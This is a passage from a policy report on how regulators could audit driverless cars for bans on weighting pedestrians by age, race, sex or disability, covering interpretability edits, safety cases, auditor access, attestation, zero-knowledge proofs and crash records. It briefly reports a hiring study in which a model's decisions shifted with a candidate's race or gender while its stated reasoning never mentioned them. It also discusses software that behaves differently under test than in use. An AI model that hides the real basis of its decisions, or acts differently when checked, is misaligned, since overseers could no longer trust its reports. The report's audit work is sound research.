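An autoencoder only approximates the network and can miss features, so an inspector who finds no age feature in the autoencoder has not shown that the network has none. Barez and colleagues, using deception as their example, consider failing to find a feature far from a useful guarantee where safety is critical.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied a more realistic decision. They asked language models whether to interview job candidates whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the name. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

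In simple tests, this instruction kept the gaps close to zero. Adding realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. For one model, Mistral Small, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Three leading commercial models of the time developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning, but returned when they were instructed to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

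A matched-pair test with scenes that are too simple can therefore pass a biased system. Reading the system's reasoning would not have revealed the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The researchers then edited the internal representations of four open models. They calculated the average activations for Black and white candidates, took the direction from one average to the other, and moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

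r′ = r − (r · u − m) u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the midpoint between the two averages. They did the same for gender, and applied both edits at every layer and to every word. The gaps fell below 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all of them. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

This is good evidence that the models used race, because changing their representation of race changed their decisions. The edit also worked when race was only implied. Some models had favoured candidates who belonged to alumni groups of historically Black universities, and the edit reduced this gap even though the direction came from a separate set of made-up examples. Because it came from those examples, the direction is less likely to carry information about prestige and location, which a university also suggests.

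The edit did not bring every gap to zero, so it does not prove that a model has stopped using race. Karvonen and Marks also found that setting the race and gender directions to zero, instead of to the midpoint, severely damaged one family of models. An inspector who used zeros might mistake that damage for evidence that the models depended on race. The researchers did not study age or disability.

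### Applying these tests to a car

These experiments used language models, but the X-ray studies by Kim and colleagues and by Askari and Golnari show that similar removals are possible in image networks. In tests of driving models, Panda and colleagues altered camera images, and Manalu and colleagues altered the written reasoning. Neither team edited a model's internal representation of a pedestrian or tested whether the model used age.

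An inspector could adapt the hiring experiment fairly directly. The inspector would run the driving network on a few thousand matched pairs and calculate the average difference in activations between the older and younger versions. In a new set of forced choices, the inspector would then shift the activations along that direction to the midpoint between older and younger, and count how many decisions changed. Shifts of the same size in random directions would serve as a control. The inspector would also need to confirm that the car still detected pedestrians and braked normally after the edit.

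This is harder in a car than in a hiring model for several reasons. Information about a pedestrian comes from several cameras and many successive images. As with erasure, if the inspector edited only one layer of a model such as Alpamayo, the information could still reach the driving decision by other routes. The age direction would probably also contain height, so the inspector would need the same-height comparison from the matched-pair test to find out which of the two affected the decision.

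A positive result would still be valuable. If shifting the age direction reversed 10 per cent of forced choices and random shifts reversed 1 per cent, the manufacturer would have to explain the difference. The manufacturer might show that the network had responded to height or posture, but under the broad rule that would be no defence if these features are part of how old someone looks.

### Whether single neurons are readable after all

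Marks and colleagues gave up on applying their method to single neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons in their circuit. Some researchers now think single neurons are much easier to understand. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that weak tools and flaws in the networks being studied had misled earlier researchers. In one early image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent were.

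Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire reached a similar conclusion about language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

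If this holds for driving networks, an inspector could look for neurons that respond to children or old people and patch them directly, without training an autoencoder. Cammarata's results on image networks are encouraging, since a car also works from images. But Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron partly by the words it makes more likely, and a network that outputs a path rather than words would need a different method. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also points out that it is unclear how far the findings apply to private models, but expects at least some of them to carry over.

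Understanding each neuron in a network would not be enough to establish whether the network uses a characteristic in a forbidden way. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An inspector of a larger network may therefore have many more neurons to check, along with all the ways they could combine, even if each one is understandable.

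### Whether a regulator can rely on these methods

The most optimistic proposals would change how developers build networks. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) want developers to train models with separate, traceable circuits and keep permanent records of which circuits contributed to a decision. They argue that a regulator could then confirm that a model's decision rules comply with anti-discrimination law. They accept that these constraints may reduce performance somewhat, and they warn of "explanation theater", in which a convincing account of a model fails under scrutiny but still satisfies an auditor.

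Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) are also optimistic, but think the field has had little practical effect so far. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes judging interpretability research by whether it helps somebody make a better decision, such as a policymaker who needs a summary of whether a system complies with a rule. By that standard, a list of active neurons would be of little use to an approval authority, and an estimate of how many forced choices change when the inspector alters age would be much more useful.

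Lan and colleagues doubt that outsiders in areas such as medicine and autonomous systems can rely on current findings, because there is no agreed way to certify them. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of how networks had learned the same mathematical task. A third study found that each explanation was partly right. If experts can disagree about networks trained on a single mathematical task, a manufacturer and an authority could easily disagree about a car. Lan and colleagues propose shared guidelines, including tests on random baselines and publication of negative results, which an authority could adopt before the science is settled.

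Researchers do not seem close to a complete account of how a large network works, which would be the best evidence that it lacks a particular mechanism. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need to monitor activations directly. Such monitoring can catch unwanted behaviour that its designers know how to look for, which is easier than proving that a network never uses age.

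These methods are therefore more useful for exposing a breach than for certifying compliance. If an authority finds a component through which age changes the car's choices, it can repeat the experiment and ask the manufacturer to explain the result. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence, because a backup component may exist, the autoencoder may have missed a feature, or the inspector may have chosen the wrong scenes. The restricted planner described earlier would make it easier to show that age is not used, because an inspector could check the few quantities that reach the planner when the car has to choose between people.

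Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports finding no mechanism should state how much of the network they examined and with which tools. A manufacturer could write, for example, that shifting the age direction at 12 of 40 layers changed 0.3 per cent of decisions in 2,000 forced choices, compared with 0.2 per cent for random shifts. It should not write that its car "does not use age". An authority could check the detailed statement and see that the manufacturer had left 28 layers untested.

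## Assembling the evidence and having an outsider check it

No single test or document can establish that a car obeys a feature rule. A test might cover only 12 of a network's 40 layers, for example. A manufacturer therefore has to assemble a compliance file containing its claims about the car, the evidence for each claim and the argument that connects them. An outsider then has to check the file, which requires access to software that manufacturers usually keep secret.

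### From one claim to many

The safety case is an existing format for organizing this evidence. In *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024), Wagner and Carlan explain that engineers start with a claim about the system and divide it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that engineers write similar cases about security and reliability, so a case about what a car bases its decisions on would extend a familiar method.

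Under the broad rule, the top claim might read:

> When software version 4.2 shifts risk from one person to another in its approved operating area, its choice does not change with those people's age, sex, race or disability, or with how these affect their appearance.

Four smaller claims can support the claim that the car complies. The design claim is that the planner does not receive the forbidden characteristics. The behaviour claim is that the car makes the same choice when a tester changes those characteristics in the pedestrian. The internals claim is that the characteristics do not reach the decision by a hidden route. The process claim is that nobody at the firm built in a preference and that its staff would have noticed one.

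According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), manufacturers could once make a case for safety by collecting the documents that standards require, but for automated driving they also have to explain how the evidence supports the conclusion. In this file, the manufacturer would explain that the design evidence covers scenes nobody has simulated, and that the behaviour tests could reveal a leak the designers overlooked.

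Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. "The planner receives nothing that reveals age, so it cannot choose by age" is a valid argument, but it is unsound if the planner receives each pedestrian's height, which can indicate age. A checker therefore has to examine both the reasoning and the facts.

### A one-page example

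Suppose a firm makes a modular robotaxi in which a small planner takes over whenever a choice shifts risk from one person to another. The figures in the firm's file are invented for this example.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | In an end-to-end car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: the planner receives only position, speed, a standard outline and road-user class | Interface specification, planner code, and a log of everything the planner received in 10,000 scenes | Position and speed reveal a little about age | Fails, because the network that chooses the path works from the camera images |
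| Behaviour: the choice stays the same when the pedestrian changes | 3,000 matched pairs without a changed choice; the same test caught a planner with a deliberate bias | Age could still matter in up to 0.1 per cent of such scenes, and more often in other kinds of scene | Still works, but less precisely if repeated runs differ |
| Internals: the perception system does not pass on age through errors in the permitted values | A probe guesses age no better from the planner's inputs than from people's true positions and speeds | A stronger probe might find a leak | Fails in this form; ablation and patching can expose a breach but not rule one out |
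| Process: nobody tuned the car to favour a group | Records of changes to the planner, training data and thresholds; interviews with engineers | Staff may not have recorded everything | Still works, but proves less, because training can produce a preference that nobody chose |

The internals claim matters even for a modular car. If the perception network consistently placed children 20 cm further from the car's path than they were, the planner would underestimate the risk to them, even though it never received their ages.

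For an end-to-end car, the manufacturer has to base most of its argument on behaviour tests. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms their networks learn, so the manufacturer usually cannot supply the rest from its own knowledge. It could make the design claim again if it added a small independent planner like the one in the example.

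A checker also has to consider whether different pieces of evidence share a weakness. Suppose the matched pairs and the probe would each miss a breach 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it only 1 per cent of the time. But if both use the same unrealistic simulated children, they may miss the same breaches, and the chance that both miss one could be close to 10 per cent. Lan and colleagues propose that audits of research on the internals of neural networks trace which assumptions, experiments and other claims each claim depends on. Doing this for the file would show how many of its entries depend on one simulator.

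### UN Regulation 185 and UL 4600

The draft UN Regulation 185 already requires a safety case, which the type-approval authority reviews, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer could attach the compliance file to this safety case as a separate branch with its own top claim.

Adding a feature rule to the regulation would not by itself ensure that anyone checks compliance with it. In September 2026, Britain told the drafting group that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no specific assessment provision (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The official guidance could help, and is due to be considered for adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

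*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how a safety case can show compliance with a requirement that has no fixed measure. For a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, the manufacturer can submit a complete table of test results. For a general requirement, it also has to argue from quantified evidence that it complies and show how the system responds in relevant scenarios. A ban on weighting people by personal characteristics is a general requirement until a regulator specifies the test and how large a difference counts as a violation.

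UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, suits such a file because it is built around claims. It covers the vehicle, the infrastructure and the firm's processes, according to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026). Two older standards are narrower. ISO 26262 deals with faults in hardware and software, and ISO 21448 deals with functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken. A car that reliably steers towards older people may have neither problem. But UL 4600 is still a safety standard, so the manufacturer itself would have to add the claim about personal characteristics.

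Reviewers of a safety case need to judge its content as well as check that it is complete. In *Assessing a Safety Case*, Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2026) recommend evaluating every piece of evidence and how well each claim is supported, both on its own and together with the other claims. They regard this as a starting point for judging whether a case is credible, not as conclusive.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through an "AI management system", which would govern how a firm handles data, development, testing and changes, instead of through technical requirements for the AI itself. One aim, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, is to avoid product-specific AI tests. Such a system would strengthen the process claim, but a feature rule also needs a test of the product.

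### What the checker can examine

A checker who has only documents can find contradictions and missing tests but has to trust the firm's results. Test queries let the checker run new scenes and see what the car does. With the model weights, the numbers a network has learned, the checker can examine and alter the network's internal calculations. Training data and code show how the network learned them, for instance whether the drivers it imitated gave children more room.

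Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot study components separately, may draw misleading conclusions from the inputs tried, and learns little about the cause of a failure. With access to the weights, an auditor can search for failures more effectively and study the network more thoroughly. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, code, data and the developer's internal test results, which help them decide where to look.

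Having the weights helps a checker find rare failures. If age changes the decision in one forced choice in 100,000, a tester who runs 3,000 random pairs has only a 3 per cent chance of including such a scene. A checker with the weights can calculate how small changes to the scene would affect the car's choice, then move step by step towards scenes in which age changes the decision. This directed search can still miss a failure.

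The argument for letting a checker see inside the network is stronger for the narrow rule than for the broad one, because the checker often needs that access to learn what the network uses age for. The broad rule is about the car's choices, which the checker can test directly with queries. But these queries need a simulator, and a checker who borrows the manufacturer's depends on the firm for both the car and its simulated surroundings. The checker should at least be able to add new streets and pedestrians.

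*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026), which covers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, also calls for deep access to non-public information. It proposes a scale of assurance levels, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification meant to withstand deception by the developer. Approval authorities could use a similar scale, requiring only documents and queries for a slow shuttle on a fixed route but access to the model's weights for a robotaxi in city traffic.

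Manufacturers have serious reasons for secrecy. Someone with access to a driving network that was expensive to train could copy its weights in minutes. An attacker with the weights could design stickers or signs that confuse the car, and street recordings contain images of people who never agreed to appear in an audit. Strawn and Sokol (2023) say in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* that researchers have yet to find the right balance between revealing a system's reasoning and protecting trade secrets.

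The carmaker may not have the information either. Nissan, for example, buys its driving network from Wayve. In October 2026 Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency discussed approving driving systems separately from vehicles, so that suppliers would share responsibility. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they expected independent audits and fewer repeated assessments, but warned that firms might withhold information and that legal responsibility could be unclear. A regulator can reduce the risk of withheld information by approving a system only if the supplier gives the checker direct access to its network.

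These reasons justify controlling access but not refusing it. A checker can work on the firm's premises without removing any material, or run approved experiments on the weights over a secure connection that returns only the results. Casper and colleagues discuss both kinds of safeguard. The public version of the report can leave out trade secrets, as long as the authority sees the full version.

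### Matching the audited model to the car

An audit does not show that a firm's cars comply if the firm installs different software in them. The EU regulation provides for a software identification number, which the European Commission defines as an identifier that the manufacturer chooses. The number helps the authority keep track of approved software, but it does not prove what a file contains.

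A checker can confirm that a car is using the tested file by means of a cryptographic hash, a formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of digits called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash, produces a 256-bit digest. Changing one weight in a network of ten billion weights produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. If the checker records the digest of the tested file and the car's file has the same digest, the two files are identical.

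The checker has to test the exact file that goes into the car. Firms often convert a network from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones so that it runs faster on a vehicle's chip. The conversion changes the digest and could reverse a choice near the tipping point. The digest should also cover the planner's code, confidence thresholds and settings, because a firm could reintroduce a preference through any of them without changing the network.

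A signed build prevents a car from running unknown software. The firm signs the digest with a secret key, and the car checks the signature with the matching public key before it starts the program. But the signature only shows that the software came from the firm. If the authority also signed the digest after the audit, and the car required both signatures, the firm could not install an unaudited version on its own.

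Hardware attestation lets an inspector check a car's software remotely. When the car starts, a secure chip calculates a digest of the software the car loads. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns the digest and that number, signed with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the firm from replaying an old answer. Without attestation, inspectors would have to examine a sample of cars. If 5 per cent of a fleet of 1,500 ran different software, a random sample of 50 cars would miss all of them about 7 per cent of the time.

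Attestation depends on the chip being secure, and a digest taken at start-up does not show whether someone altered the program later. The same program can also behave differently in tests and on the road. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution fully only during them. An inspector who compared digests would have found nothing wrong. A driving network could respond differently to simulated images than to real ones, so the checker should repeat some matched pairs with dummies on a track.

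### Proving a property without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a firm prove a statement about its network without showing the network to anyone. For a driverless car, it could work as follows:

1. The firm combines its weights with a long random number and publishes the digest. This is its commitment. Nobody can work out the weights from the digest, and the firm cannot later substitute other weights without changing it.
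2. The authority publishes a property to prove, such as "on these 2,000 matched pairs, the network chooses the same side in both versions".
3. The firm runs the network on the pairs and translates the calculation into equations that hold only if every step is correct and the result has the property. It then produces a proof that it knows weights that satisfy the equations and match the commitment.
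4. The authority checks the proof against the digest and the property. It learns that the property holds but nothing else about the weights.

The order matters, because a firm that saw the pairs before committing could train its network to pass them.

Many systems can make the proof much shorter than the calculation by turning the equations into polynomials and comparing them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the system picks the point from 2⁶¹ possible values, a false equation has less than one chance in two trillion of passing. The firm also mixes in random numbers so that nobody can learn anything about the weights from the values it reveals.

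FairProof, which Yadav and colleagues presented in 2024, proves something close to the decision definition. It certifies that a person would receive the same result even if a sensitive attribute, such as sex, were different and the other attributes changed by up to a stated amount. However, the researchers tested it on networks with only a few neurons in each hidden layer, and each proof took minutes.

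Later systems handle larger networks. OATH (2024), by Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, checks a sample of the answers a service has already given its customers. They report that it runs 1,343 times faster than earlier work on neural networks and can handle tens of millions of parameters, the numbers a network learns. FairZK (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, calculates a limit on how unfair the network can be from its weights and summary information about the data, without running it on individual cases. It produced a proof for a network of 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

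NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 has about 10 billion parameters, roughly 200 times as many. Proofs at that scale are possible for a simpler statement. With zkLLM (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved in under 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion parameters had calculated its output correctly. If a driving network needed the full 15 minutes for each run, 2,000 matched pairs (4,000 runs) would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks on one machine. A manufacturer with many machines could manage that. Alpamayo would probably take longer, because it also writes out its reasoning.

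The harder problem is that a proof cannot show whether the stated property matches the legal rule. FairProof needs data with a separate column for sex or age, which a camera image lacks. OATH and FairZK compare results between groups, which suits a rule about outcomes but not a rule about which features the system may use. The matched-pair property in the example comes closer, but somebody still has to decide whether a child's gait counts as appearance and whether the 2,000 scenes are realistic. If they get either wrong, even a mathematically correct proof will not show that the car complies with the rule.

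The proof also applies only to the committed weights. The authority has to confirm that the car runs those weights, and that any rounding the proof system requires does not change the network's choices.

An authority that can inspect the weights on site gains fairly little from a zero-knowledge proof. The proof would be more useful to countries that accept another country's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether a paragraph on authorities' competencies in the draft Regulation 185 also applied to authorities that receive an approval. Britain replied that it applied only to those that grant one. With the proof, a receiving country could check one stated property itself without asking the manufacturer for the weights.

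### Who chooses the tests and who pays

A firm that controls the explanations or the tests can make the results misleading. Under the UN approach, the manufacturer assembles the safety case, including the supporting tests. Authorities can then demand demonstrations, audits or further testing, as Sidley notes of the parallel technical regulation. For a feature rule, authorities should use that power routinely, because the manufacturer can easily choose tests that avoid the few scenes in which its car behaves badly.

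The authority could publish the kinds of scene it will use but choose the actual scenes at random after the firm has committed to its software. The firm would then know what standard it had to meet, but could not prepare for particular streets or pedestrians. The firm's own tests would still be useful because its engineers know the car's weak points. The compliance file should list all of these tests, including those the car failed, so that the checker can see what the firm chose not to emphasise.

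Payment also affects what checkers report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

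Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging a neural network, but repeat measurements should work at least as well for the behaviour tests, because a second checker can rerun the same matched pairs on the same file. They would work less well for the internals claim, where two competent checkers may reasonably choose different methods.

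In Europe, the manufacturer usually pays the organisation that tests its vehicle. To make the checker less dependent on the manufacturer, a legislature could charge manufacturers a fixed fee, let the authority assign the checker, and have a second checker repeat part of the work. The main obstacle is a shortage of people who understand both driving systems and the internal workings of neural networks. Many of them work for manufacturers or hope to, so the authority may have to train its own staff and limit how soon checkers can join a firm they have audited.

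The industry also has a role in interpreting the rules. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's new workshop on implementing Regulation 185 confirmed its co-secretaries as the TÜV Association, which represents testing organisations, and OICA, which represents carmakers. Governments hold the chairs, and the European Transport Safety Council has joined several of them in proposing amendments to the related drafting group, so industry is not the only group with a say. Groups that represent older or disabled pedestrians would have a particular interest in which tests an authority uses, and the authority should consult them before it settles the test scenes.

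Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Without that disclosure, a buyer or a court could not tell whether the checker spent two months working on the model's weights or an afternoon reading the manufacturer's documents. For a driverless car, the published report should also name who selected the checker, who paid and who chose the scenes.

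## Keeping the proof valid after updates and crashes

An audit report covers one version of a car's software. A robotaxi company may replace that version within weeks, and the new one could treat pedestrians differently even if nobody intended it to.

### Why the evidence expires

Retraining can bring back a characteristic that engineers had removed. Suppose they removed age from a representation by subtracting the one direction along which children and adults differ. If they later train the network on new recordings, it may encode age along a slightly different direction, which the old edit only partly removes. If the angle between the two directions is θ, the share of the difference between children and adults that survives is

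surviving share = sin θ

At 10 degrees, 17 per cent of the difference remains, and at 30 degrees, half remains. Training also tends to bring back information about age, because it helps a network predict how people move. Engineers can recalculate the edit after each round of training, but they then have a new system to test.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a regulator allows the room a car leaves older and younger people to differ by up to 2 cm, and the manufacturer compares each monthly update only with the previous one. If every update moves the car half a centimetre closer to older people, each one passes, but after a year the difference is 6 cm. The manufacturer therefore has to measure the full difference between age groups in every version.

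Frequent testing makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5 per cent risk of one, a car that ignores age has a 46 per cent chance of failing at least one of twelve monthly tests. A failed test should lead to a second one with new scenes and a pass mark set in advance, so that the manufacturer cannot repeat the test until the car passes.

### When an update needs a new approval

The EU regulation requires driverless cars to support software updates and to comply with UN Regulation 156, which covers updates to all kinds of vehicle software. Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates and must assess whether each update affects anything an authority has approved. If an update leads to an extended or new approval, the software identification number must change.

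Under EU type-approval law, the authority can revise the documents after a change if it needs no further tests. It extends the approval if it does need tests or if details on the certificate change, and it requires a new approval if the changes are too substantial for an extension.

The European Commission requires a component's identification to change when new software alters its function "as far as this Regulation is concerned", and the manufacturer is the first to assess whether an update does so. An update that made the car favour the young would qualify, because the regulation bans such weighting. But if retraining a network to brake more smoothly also introduced that preference, the manufacturer would not discover it unless it tested for such preferences.

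A regulator could instead require tests according to what the manufacturer changed, whether or not the identification number changes:

| Change | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|
| Detection threshold | Miss rates by group, then matched pairs |
| Retrained perception network | Miss rates, matched pairs, and a probe of what the planner receives |
| Retrained planner or end-to-end network | All behaviour tests and the tests inside the network |
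| Conversion to a smaller number format | Matched pairs close to the tipping point |
| New city | Matched pairs in scenes from that city |
| New simulator, same car software | Validation of the simulated people, and the test on a deliberately biased car |

The regulation also provides for periodic checks. The safety management certificate lasts at most three years, and the manufacturer's annual report to the authority must show that the system still meets the regulation's performance requirements, which include the ban. However, the European Commission's list of events to report covers things like failures, crashes and tampering, so a manufacturer could complete the report without examining how the car chooses between people. In May 2026, the group that drafted UN Regulation 185 listed "system updates and thresholds" as a topic for future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

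### What a car has to record

After a crash, investigators depend on the data the car stored. The EU's list of data to be stored is in points 9.1 to 9.7 of Annex II, and Germany's is in section 1g of the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, 1909, last amended in May 2026).

| | EU regulation | German Act |
|---|---|---|
| Events that trigger storage | 17 kinds, including emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, failures, lane changes and requests to a remote operator | Accidents and near misses, unplanned swerves or lane changes, disruptions, and interventions by the human supervisor |
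| Data stored | Type of event, its reason "as appropriate", date, time and position | Position, speed, acceleration, weather and surroundings, periods of autonomous driving, manoeuvres the supervisor approved, safety systems, lights, power supply, network quality and outside commands |
| Identification | Software number or version | Software version and vehicle identification number |
| What the car perceived about each pedestrian | Not required | Not required |
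| Manoeuvres the planner compared, and their costs | Not required | Not required |

The EU regulation does not define the "reason" in its list. An entry such as "pedestrian in path" would explain why the car began an emergency manoeuvre, but not why it steered towards the old man instead of the girl. The recorded time only has to be accurate to within one second, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres. If the car has an event data recorder, investigators must also be able to retrieve the types of event from at least the 30 seconds before the recorder was triggered.

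The draft UN Regulation 185 requires more. The drafting group has accepted a correction, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that makes it mandatory to store images from 7 seconds before a triggering event until 7 seconds after it. In February 2026 the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain also proposed changes to the provisions on "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). A list of detected objects could prove that the car had detected both pedestrians, which an investigator needs to know, but it would not show how the planner weighed them.

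These records omit why the car chose one manoeuvre over another because they are meant to answer other questions. TRL, a British transport research company, writes in *Preparing for UN ADS regulation* that the detailed crash data help to answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?" An investigator can answer both without knowing the reason for the car's choice.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows what such records can miss. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres as it pulled over. Cruise traced the dragging to its software, which had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. That error was visible only in the software's internal data, since video could show the car's movement but not how the software had classified the collision.

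### What a replay needs, and its cost to privacy

To replay a decision exactly, an investigator needs the original data from every camera and lidar, the time at which each image reached the network, and whatever the network had retained from earlier moments. The investigator also needs the same program, including its weights, settings and random seeds. A compressed video from one camera would help to reconstruct the scene, but the network might respond differently to it than to the original data.

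The planner's comparison takes up much less space than the original sensor data. Six cameras that each produce ten 12-megabyte images a second would fill about 10 gigabytes in 14 seconds. Over the same period, a planner that considers 200 manoeuvres and 20 people ten times a second, and stores three numbers for each combination, would fill about 7 megabytes. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that storage is no reason to leave out the comparison. An end-to-end network has no such comparison to store, so its manufacturer would have to keep the sensor data.

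The manufacturer also has to keep old software, because without it an investigator could know which version a car was using and still be unable to run it. The European Commission's regulation requires the manufacturer to store every version of a simulator that produced data for certification, and to keep its confidential safety analyses for ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. It does not expressly require an archive of every software version the cars have used.

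Storing street images affects people who have nothing to do with a crash. If each of 1,500 cars had one near miss a week, the fleet would store 78,000 clips a year, most of them showing people who were never hurt. Blurring their faces would alter the images, which could change the car's choice in a replay. A better safeguard is to overwrite the recording continuously, save it only after a collision or a serious near miss, and encrypt it so that the company and the authority must both agree to open it.

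Lawmakers should not require the car to record each pedestrian's estimated age. A car that never estimates age would have to start doing so, and the manufacturer would be creating information that the planner is not supposed to use. If the images survive, an investigator can estimate the pedestrians' ages from them afterwards.

### Investigating a single crash

Suppose the robotaxi swerved left and hit the old man. The investigator first has to obtain the data. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper stores the data, and the keeper of a robotaxi is usually the company that operates the service. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand the data in order to monitor safe operation. Section 1g(7) also lets the injured man ask the keeper for data he needs for a legal claim.

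The investigator then reruns the original recording on the software version that was in the car. If the car does not choose the same manoeuvre, something is missing, and there is no point in changing the pedestrian yet. If it does, the investigator rebuilds the scene in a simulator and applies the matched-pair method to it, with small random variations in sensor noise. The results might look like this:

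| Scene | Runs out of 100 in which the car goes left |
|---|---|
| Original scene | 96 |
| The old man removed and redrawn as himself | 95 |
| A 30-year-old in the old man's place | 19 |
| The old man and the girl change places | 2 |

The second row is a control, which shows that editing the image made almost no difference. The third row shows that the man's apparent age affected the result. Dividing 19 by 95 gives 0.2, so about 80 per cent of the collisions on the left would not have happened if a 30-year-old had been standing there. An English civil court, which asks what is more likely than not, could accept that as proof that age caused the man's injury. A German judge has to be personally convinced and might require more evidence.

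Under the broad rule, one reliable result like this is enough to show a breach. Under the narrow rule, the investigator must also rule out permitted reasons, such as the car's estimates of movement or injury. The European ban covers only unavoidable danger, so the manufacturer can argue that braking in a straight line would have spared both people. If so, the car drove badly, but the ban would not apply. The planner's list of rejected manoeuvres would help to settle whether the danger was avoidable.

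If the car goes left just as often with a 30-year-old there, changing the man's age alone would not have saved him, but the software may still be biased. A collision may have been so much more likely on the right that no realistic preference could have changed the choice. A preference may also show only when the two people change places, as with the earlier planner that counted remaining years. The investigator should therefore swap them and move them closer to the point where the car would switch sides. A bias that appears only after these changes is evidence against the software, but not evidence that age caused this man's injury.

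### Withdrawal, recall and fines

Under EU type-approval law, an authority that finds a breach can restrict sales, order a recall or require the manufacturer to correct the breach. Non-compliance is sufficient grounds, so the authority does not have to prove that the car is more dangerous overall. It can also withdraw the safety management certificate if the manufacturer does not immediately address major failings, and the vehicle type may then lose its approval. The European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle, or up to €45 million for a fleet of 1,500.

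In Germany, a manufacturer that challenges the withdrawal of its operating permit cannot keep its cars on the road in the meantime, because section 1e(5) removes the usual suspensive effect of an appeal. A mistaken finding is therefore expensive even if it is later overturned. An authority should have a second team repeat the replay before it stops a whole fleet, unless the cars pose an immediate danger.

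Many recalls will be software updates, which are quick. But if the manufacturer removes the preference by retraining the network, it has to rerun the tests on the new version. Until it has done so, it could restrict the cars to lower speeds, at which they can usually stop in time and rarely have to choose between people.

Enforcement also depends on honest disclosure. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the San Francisco crash, partly because the state's motor vehicle department concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a $500,000 fine.

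### Compensation under the new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise from later updates under their control. Its recitals treat a product that a software update substantially modifies as a new product from the date of the update, so an older car could come under the directive after such an update.

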